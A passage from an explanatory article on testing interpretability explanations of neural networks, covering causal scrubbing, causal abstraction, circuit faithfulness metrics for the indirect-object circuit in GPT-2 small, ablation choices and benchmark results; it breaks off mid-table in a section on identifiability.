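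Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), whose right answer is yes. The test first draws another input on which D's answer would be yes, say (8, 0, 4). On that input, A's check should succeed and B's should fail. So A can receive any input whose first digit is above 3, say (4, 1, 9), and B can receive any input whose second digit is 3 or less, say (2, 3, 6). C receives a random input, (1, 7, 5). Only the first digit is supposed to affect A, so A keeps its 4 and takes the other two digits from yet another random input, which makes (4, 9, 2). B likewise keeps its 3 and takes new random digits for the rest, which makes (6, 3, 8).

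D now combines A's activation on (4, 9, 2), B's on (6, 3, 8) and C's on (1, 7, 5). No part of the network has run on (5, 6, 7). If the explanation is right, the answer is still yes.

Now suppose the explanation is wrong, and C checks the second digit while B does nothing. The original network still answers every question correctly. But scrubbing gives C a random input each time, so the network sometimes answers yes when both digits are small and sometimes answers no when only the second is large. If the digits 0 to 9 are equally common, the scrubbed network is wrong 19% of the time.

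### Case study: induction heads

Redwood first applied the method to real text using a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* identifies two induction heads in the second layer. At a token such as "Ada", an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous "Ada". The researchers tested only on text ending in tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two heads ran on unrelated text. The scores below are shares of this 0.053 gap.

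An attention head uses three signals. The *query* encodes what information to look for, the *keys* encode what information is available at each earlier position, and the *values* are the information the head copies. In the textbook account of induction, the queries and values depend only on the token at their position, and the keys come only from a first-layer head that records which token came before each one. The researchers scrubbed each signal separately and then all three together.

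| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

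The textbook account recovers about a third of what the heads contribute. The researchers had asked some of the people who first described induction heads to guess the figure, and their guesses were in roughly the right range, so they already knew the account was incomplete.

The researchers weren't satisfied with 91% either, because an explanation that leaves four heads alone makes few claims about them. Making the explanation more specific about three of the heads lowered the score by five points. This trade-off between specificity and score occurs throughout causal scrubbing, because the more an explanation claims, the more swaps it permits and the more chances it has to fail. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the explanation claims.

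Even the 86% explanation is rather limited. In these experiments, the small graph is the network's own graph with some connections removed, and each node stands only for its own activation. The score is therefore evidence about which paths carry information, but not about what the network does with that information along the way.

### Case study: balanced brackets

The other network is a three-layer transformer that reads up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they balance. On random sequences its loss is 0.0003 and it is almost never wrong. Redwood's researchers had already analyzed it by hand and concluded that two attention heads check that there are as many opening as closing brackets and that the first one is an opening bracket. In their account, a third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*,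 by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, reports test results for versions of this account. The row for a constant guess is added here for comparison.

| What was tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| The heads check equal counts and depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how the two counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
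| Adds how the depth head gets its information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| The same guess for every sequence | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| The network's answers, shuffled among the sequences | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The fullest explanation, whose test mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs, recovers 72%. But only 26% of the random sequences balance, so predicting a 26% chance of balancing every time, regardless of the brackets, would give a loss of 0.573, less than half of 1.22. On the researchers' own scale, this constant guess recovers 87%.

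The scale allows this because its zero point is such a high loss. Chan and colleagues took the loss of shuffled answers as the baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes, and someone with no idea why would have to treat its answers as unrelated to the sequences. The network gives nearly all its answers with extreme confidence, and shuffling keeps that confidence while making 39% of the answers wrong. The loss on a wrong answer averages about 11. The constant guess is never confident, so its loss never exceeds 1.35.

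Redwood's researchers conceded that they should have put the constant guess in their table, but they still thought the 72% meant something. Scrubbing preserves the network's confidence, so each mistake the scrubbed network makes adds a lot to the loss. They expected that simply rescaling its confidence would bring the loss far below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures give them some support, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time and the constant guess 74%. But this supports the explanation more than the percentage. A guess that uses no information about the input can score 87%, so 72% can't mean that the researchers understood 72% of the network.

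Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's designers, came to a similar view. In comments on *Causal Scrubbing* a few months later, he wrote that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct at 95%, but at the scores his team got, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough to use or so incomplete as to be worthless. In a later review, he described the project's core contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to give up the field. He thinks nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy.

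Another commenter worried that causal scrubbing sets too high a bar for what counts as a real circuit. The designers hold that the bar comes from the explanation. The claim that a head only checks the first digit implies that swapping the other digits won't hurt the model's performance, so if it does, something in the claim is false. The score doesn't settle how bad it is for an explanation to be somewhat false, and that question remains open.

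### Wrong explanations that pass

A low score shows that something is wrong with an explanation, but a high score is weaker evidence that the explanation is right. Scrubbing tests one very demanding prediction, and a false explanation can lead to true predictions.

If two properties always occur together in a dataset, scrubbing can't tell which of them a component detects. The bracket study had a milder form of this problem. The researchers first left the check on the first bracket out of their explanation and still recovered 88%. Most sequences with equal counts start with an opening bracket anyway or fail some other check, so the two versions of the explanation rarely disagree. If the researchers had seen only the 88%, they would have had no particular reason to keep looking.

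A vague explanation can also pass. For example, if the small graph has a single node that stands for "the sorted list", a network passes whether it sorts by picking or by merging, the two methods from the first section, because scrubbing compares only the node's output. At the extreme, an explanation with one node for the whole network, "it gives the right answer", recovers 100% of a perfect network's loss.

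A more detailed explanation can fail the test. Suppose the explanation is that one part of the network holds the first pair sorted and another holds the second pair sorted, and the list is 5, 2, 8, 1. The test may take the first part's activation from the list 5, 2, 9, 7 and the second part's from 3, 4, 8, 1. In a network that merges, these activations hold (2, 5) and (1, 8), and the answer is still 1, 2, 5, 8. In a network that picks, they hold (2, 5) and (4, 8), and the answer is 2, 5, 4, 8.

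Causal scrubbing can distinguish two algorithms with the same input-output map if the explanation gives their steps separate nodes. Otherwise, every implementation that produces the right values on the test data passes, including any that would behave differently on other data. Before the test, researchers may also rewrite the network's graph into any form with the same outputs, even a lookup table. Chan and colleagues describe this freedom as one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

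Cancelling errors are a more serious problem, because they can let through an explanation with the wrong input-output map. Take a network that adds up a list whose last entry is always +1 or −1, and whose answer is always 2 too high. Someone explains it as adding up everything except the last entry. Scrubbing replaces the last entry with a random one:

- Half the time the entry stays the same, and the error is still 2.
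- A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, and the error drops to 0.
- A quarter of the time −1 becomes +1, and the error grows to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%. This can happen only if the network makes mistakes. If its loss is already zero, scrubbing cannot produce improvements to cancel the errors it introduces.

An explanation can also score too high because of what it omits. A network may have a rule of thumb and a separate circuit that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, the suppressing circuit only hurts performance. If the explanation leaves that circuit out, scrubbing scrambles it and the network does better than it should, which can hide other omissions. Something like this seems to have happened with the brackets. One version of the explanation recovered 77%. The researchers then split the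 depth head's input into several terms and let the test draw each term from a different sequence. The score should have fallen under this stricter test, but it rose to 84% because mixing the terms washed out a signal that had been causing wrong answers. The researchers didn't consider the improvement legitimate.

### Scoring each input, and choosing the worst swaps

Comparing the scrubbed and original losses on each input before averaging keeps errors from cancelling. In the list example, the error changes by 2 on half the inputs, so the average change is 1, whereas the ordinary score is 0. Redwood's researchers have started looking at individual inputs. They originally used averages because, as the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* explains, an explanation that had to match every input would also have to account for any noise in the network's behaviour. Even a network with random weights would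 need a full explanation, though it does nothing interesting. Someone who wants to know why a model performs well on average may not care about the noise.

Per-example scoring also does not address vague explanations or scrambled suppressors. For scrambled suppressors, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make an explanation more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed behaviour most. In the bracket study, the adversary could require all the terms to come from the same sequence, which the explanation also permits, and the 84% would fall back to 77%. Goodfire's search for the most damaging masks, described in the previous section, applies the same idea to weights. But that search, when run long enough, broke a decomposition that may have been largely right.

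### Causal abstraction: swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not change the answer, and it never compares the network's output with the explanation's output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been developing a method that makes this comparison, called causal abstraction. A researcher names an algorithm and tests whether changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

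The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, then adds the third. On the input (4, 5, 6), this algorithm has an intermediate total of 9. If we put that 9 into the algorithm while it works on (1, 3, 5), its answer changes from 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. We then run the network on (1, 3, 5), but replace the activation of the neuron we think holds the total with its activation from the run on (4, 5, 6). If the network now outputs 14, that is evidence that the neuron holds the total. If the neuron held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the output would be 1 + (5 + 6) = 12.

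This operation is an *interchange intervention*, and the share of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer is its *interchange intervention accuracy*. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100% on the swaps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

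where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition holds if changing the network and then translating gives the same result as changing the algorithm directly.

In a real network, a variable seldom sits in one neuron. Researchers therefore look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates between two runs, reverse the map and let the network continue. They usually restrict the map to linear functions such as rotations, and train it to maximize interchange accuracy.

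### Any network, any algorithm

The restriction to linear maps matters. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. These assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers, and that a layer's activations can be set to make the later layers produce any output.

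The rough reason is that if no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input, and a powerful enough map can recover it. The map can then work out what the algorithm would do and pick activations that lead the later layers to the required answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network hardly matters.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this. They used the task from the first section, in which a model has to end a sentence such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also found near-perfect maps for the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. An earlier study of a simpler task had found that the first layer was the easiest to match with the algorithm. When they repeated that study with more powerful maps,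 the first layer no longer stood out.

This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some of it in other ways. If they allow any map, the test proves nothing. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. But they found that as the Pythia models train, simpler maps become sufficient for perfect interchange accuracy on the name task, which suggests that a map's complexity is informative. Researchers could at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does.

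Philosophers of mind have met this problem before. They used to say that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping exists from its physical states to the computation's states, until a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many of them that this standard was too loose. Geiger and colleagues agree that, for neural networks too, one has to say which mappings are admissible, since loose rules allow too many claims about what a network represents. They think the best way to pursue this question is through generalisation and prediction, judging a mapping by what it gets right beyond the cases used to find it.

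A linear restriction doesn't seem to be enough by itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. Rotations alone were too weak to find meaningful representations in some tasks. A more flexible linear map could find more, but in one test it found a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, if researchers check whether the pathways are real.

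## Whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour it is meant to explain

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both require a researcher to say what the parts of a network compute. Many researchers start with a smaller claim, that a particular set of components, called a circuit, carries out a behaviour without needing the rest of the network. They can test this before anyone knows what the components do, by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. This measure is called the circuit's *faithfulness*.

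### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one in the first section, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification*. The circuit they found for it became the most studied in a language model.

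"Interpretability in the Wild" measured GPT-2 small's performance by the *logit difference* between the right name and the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

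A simple recipe solves the task: find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this recipe. Three groups of heads do the main work:

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group away from "John".
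- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Induction heads, together with previous token heads, detect the repeated name by a second route. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps to limit the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads do little until researchers knock out the three ordinary name movers. The backups then take over, so the logit difference falls by only 5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

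The S-inhibition heads could be passing on either the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence. To separate the two, the researchers took these heads' activations from altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong, and put them into the original run. The logit difference came out close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 if the signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is random. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

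Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks, layer normalisations and embeddings running when they tested the circuit. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP blocks left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads can't do the task alone, and the explanation doesn't cover what the MLP blocks contribute. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

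### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes information about which name is repeated. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ the circuit's. The researchers proposed three criteria.

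A circuit is **faithful** if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the circuit. For the 26-head circuit, the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56, so people usually report that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires that the circuit include everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a network has two identical circuits that do the same job in parallel. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one is missing half of the mechanism. Knocking out the known circuit exposes the omission, because the explanation then predicts failure while the network carries on. In general, for every set $K$ of the circuit's components, the *incompleteness score*

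$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$ and $M \setminus K$ is the model without it.

**Minimality** requires that the circuit contain nothing unnecessary. For each component $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other components for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

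The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. Removing one of two parallel circuits has no effect until the other is gone.

The circuit did reasonably well on minimality, since every component could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. But when they built subsets one component at a time to widen the gap between the two, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

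Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would favour the circuit they knew was missing parts. Random knockouts easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the more determined search found about equally bad failures in both circuits.

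### Turning the gap into a percentage

The 87% compares the circuit with zero, but a model with every component ablated may not score zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore measure both the model and the circuit from the score of the empty circuit, $\varnothing$:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference. This is the same arithmetic as loss recovered, and it depends on the baseline in the same way.

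Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0 in favour of "Mary", and a circuit gets 2.4. If the researchers ablate with averages that favour neither name, the empty circuit scores 0 and the faithfulness is $2.4/3.0 = 80\%$. If they instead use activations from a sentence in which "John" is the right answer, the empty circuit scores about −3.0, because its output is in effect the model's output on that other sentence. The faithfulness becomes $(2.4 + 3.0)/(3.0 + 3.0) = 90\%$. A circuit that favours neither name would score 0% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

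*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses another version, $f = 1 - \text{KL}/\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, which compares the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the model's. $\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence when every connection is cut. A circuit could match the model's logit difference exactly and still score badly on this measure if it spread much of its probability over tokens that aren't names.

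### The same circuit, different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure to measure faithfulness. When they retested the indirect-object circuit with different procedures, its faithfulness score changed a great deal.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for everything downstream. Ablating an edge replaces it for only one recipient, so a head can send its real output to one component and a replacement to another. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges at the sentence positions that the circuit specifies gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because this test best matches the original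 claim. Ablating with activations from other sentences gave lower scores than ablating with averages, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than respecting the specified positions. The number of sentences used to compute the average also affected the score.

The score also depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is divided by the model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives $2.0/2.25 \approx 89\%$. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing first also produced much higher scores on the real circuit. It makes the average unstable, because the denominator is near zero on prompts where the model barely prefers either name, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

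Those extremes are partly an artefact, but results also vary widely across ordinary prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but overshoots or undershoots it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. None of these tests shows whether the circuit would work on reworded prompts.

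"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" argues that the choice of ablation partly decides what the circuit has to explain. Its example is a tiny transformer that other researchers compiled from a written program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the signal with one from another input, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out. An earlier study tested three automatic search methods that used resample ablation, but graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none fully recovered it. All three perfectly recovered the circuit that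 resample ablation requires.

In the "Mary and John" example, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the machinery for deciding to output a name at all. Mean ablation takes that decision as given, so the circuit needs only the machinery that picks the right name. Both are sensible tests, but a score of 87% on one is little evidence of how the circuit would score on the other.

### Is there a best way to remove a component?

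Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that some ablations measure a component's importance better than others, because replacing its activation can hurt a model in two ways. *Deletion* removes information the model needed. *Spoofing* puts in misleading information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects how much the component matters.

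Their proposal is to replace the component's activation, $A$, with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with the component fixed at $a$. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so deletion is total. Zero, the mean and a random activation from another input are also independent of the input, and none of them can do less damage than $a^*$. Any extra damage they do must therefore be spoofing. On the indirect-object task, the damage from optimal ablation for a typical component was only 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resampling. Most of what the older methods measured was apparently spoofing.

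The effect also holds for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation diverged from the model 32% less than the best circuit under ablation with matched counterfactual sentences, 62% less than the best under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best under resampling.

Li and Janson also compared the hand-found circuit with the best circuits an optimiser could find. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less divergence than the hand-found one. Under the other methods, an optimiser could find circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found one and 84% to 85% less divergence. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-found circuit came from careful study and probably contains the important parts. But faithfulness is supposed to test whether hand-found circuits are right, so a metric's agreement with them is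 weak evidence that the metric is good. Optimal ablation also trains its constants on the task. They can't reveal which name is correct in a given sentence, but they can help with anything that all the sentences have in common, such as producing a name.

### What the benchmark standardised

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in April 2025, fixes one answer to each of these questions. Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, which supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit circuits for scoring on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the private set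 contains names that are not in the public data.

The benchmark scores methods for finding circuits, not single circuits. A method has to supply circuits $C_k$ containing at most a share $k$ of the model's edges, for ten values of $k$ from 0.1% to 100%. A circuit made of whole components counts as including all their outgoing edges, and one made of single neurons counts as including a fraction of them, so circuits of different kinds are comparable. The faithfulness formula then gives two scores:

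$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is high when circuits do the task well. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is low when circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly. Mueller and colleagues separated them because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both. The difference between them is clear on the indirect-object task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition built on the benchmark, in which a combination of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small. Its circuits, averaged over sizes, preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. Leaving out heads that push against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, is an easy way to get such a score, so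 CPR is a poor guide to whether a circuit explains the model.

CMD has a different weakness, because small circuits have little effect on it. Both integrals run over the share of edges, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and one recent version of the hand-found circuit uses 963 of them, or 3%. If a method's circuits were useless below that size and perfect above it, its CMD would be about 0.03. Several of the benchmark's better methods score about 0.03 on this task. Random circuits score 0.75, so the methods have clearly found something, but a low CMD is weak evidence about the small circuits people hope to understand.

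The benchmark allows useful comparisons. Methods that score edges beat methods that score whole heads by a wide margin. Performance also varies by model. In the competition, a method that traces entire paths from input to output had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B on the same task, where random circuits score 0.72. Science questions were harder than name completion. The best baseline for Llama had a CMD of 0.18 on the harder set of science questions, compared with 0.01 on name completion.

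Mueller and colleagues also trained one small model to use a circuit they had chosen, and checked how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on this measure and a perfect one scores 1. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring the effect of every edge exactly scored 0.28, although it gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time misses how they interact. Even so, a method can do very well on faithfulness in one network and fail to find a known circuit in another.

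Not everyone has adopted the benchmark. Khadka, who in 2026 trained a single program to find circuits for many behaviours in GPT-2 small, adds three checks to a faithfulness score. Removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail to reproduce it, and the circuit should contain the heads that earlier human studies identified. Khadka's circuits did well on all three checks. The circuit for subject-verb agreement, for example, contained 11 of the 12 known heads. The first check is valuable because it measures what the model does without the circuit, while faithfulness measures what the circuit does alone. But beating a random circuit is not hard, and agreement with human studies is only as reliable as those studies.

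### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the circuit with the higher score is the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of components, so that neither could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

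Each circuit $S$ got two scores. The first was its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts,

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

which is higher the closer the circuit's output probabilities are to the model's. The second, $Q(S)$, was the share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included. (For one task, in which the model has to complete a year with a later one, $Q$ was the share of valid completions.) A *misranking* is a pair in which the circuit with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$.

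The researchers first made circuits by hand, swapping randomly chosen components of a known circuit for components outside it and varying the number swapped. They did this for four tasks in ordinary trained language models, including one on indirect objects, and for ten small models that other researchers had trained to use known circuits. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the score. With resampling, which replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs on the four language-model tasks. Zero ablation was far worse, misranking 53.4% of pairs on the year-completion task, so choosing the circuit with the lower faithfulness would have worked better there.

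They then ran four automatic search methods, 30 times each on each of the 14 tasks, and compared the resulting circuits. EAP estimates the importance of every edge from gradients, and EAP-IG does this more accurately by using several steps. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal does too much harm. Edge-SP trains a mask over the edges. For the four language-model tasks, the table shows the share of circuit pairs that faithfulness misranked. The figure in brackets is the average number of percentage points by which the chosen circuit's $Q$ was lower in those pairs.

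| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Random guessing would misrank half of the pairs if there were no ties. Faithfulness misranks far fewer with resampling, but only slightly fewer with zero ablation. Changing the formula doesn't help much. Under resampling, faithfulness misranked 16.4% of pairs when measured by logit difference, 17.6% by probability difference and 18.0% by KL divergence.

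Most of the mistakes under resampling are small. A circuit's $Q$ comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations each, so on most of these tasks a gap of one percentage point is 3 answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may be practically tied, with chance deciding which circuit looks better. But this can't explain all the mistakes, because among the hand-made circuits for the four language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling involve a gap of at least five points.

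The two scores also measure somewhat different things. A circuit can shift the probabilities slightly and flip a close decision, or shift them a lot and leave every answer the same. Geng and colleagues accept that the two rankings needn't be identical, but find that the difference at least sometimes leads people to choose worse circuits.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues blame the test itself, because ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. They call this *context distortion*. Suppose a head inside the circuit copies the right name, but relies on a head outside it for a signal about where the sentence began. If the test takes that signal from a different sentence, the copying head may attend to the wrong position. A rival circuit that doesn't depend on the outside signal will keep working in the test, even if it plays a smaller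 part in the intact model. This resembles Li and Janson's spoofing, but spoofing can also hurt one circuit more than another and so change which one scores higher.

To check the explanation, the researchers selected 100 pairs that had a gap in $Q$ of at least half a point and that faithfulness misranked on both the validation prompts and the new ones. Without changing the circuits themselves, they restored some of the signals that the intact model would have sent into the circuits from outside, then recomputed faithfulness. For each pair they tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups of outside connections down to 5%. They counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

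They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. For 60 pairs, a selection at the 5% level was enough, and a typical repair at that level restored the inputs to a single component, about 17 connections. A few outside signals can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the context, but weaker evidence about why the rankings were wrong. With up to 50 attempts per pair, the search would probably find some repairs even if the restored signals had no special importance, although the check on new prompts guards against many of these. The result would also mean less if the same search could turn correct rankings into wrong ones just as easily.

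Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ is an imperfect measure. They compute it with resampling too, so it favours circuits that do better in a distorted context. When faithfulness also uses resampling, both scores come from the same kind of context, so distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. Part of the disagreement must come from comparing whole distributions in one case and single answers in the other, or from using different prompts.

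A high $Q$ doesn't guarantee that a circuit is the real mechanism either. In one of the ten small models, the circuit the model was trained to use agrees with the model on 97.8% of answers, while the circuits from each of the four search methods average between 98.5% and 100%. Choosing by $Q$ would usually mean rejecting the known mechanism. In another case, the published circuit for completing Python documentation reproduces only 34% of its model's answers, and the search methods' circuits do about as badly, averaging between 28% and 37%.

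Restoring outside signals can't replace faithfulness as it stands, because those signals might supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself, and any circuit will look good if enough of them are restored. Geng and colleagues suggest listing the outside signals a circuit depends on and considering whether their sources belong in the circuit. Researchers don't yet know how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

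### Several circuits, all perfect

Even a perfect score might not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests in mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a network. They borrowed the idea of *identifiability* from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it.

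Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Interpreting the neurons in these circuits as logic gates gave 25 different accounts that fitted the activations exactly.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network, as causal abstraction does. Two natural algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and answers 1 if both checks succeed. The other checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and answers 1 if either check succeeds.

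| A, B | At least one? | Not both? | Only A? | Only B? | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
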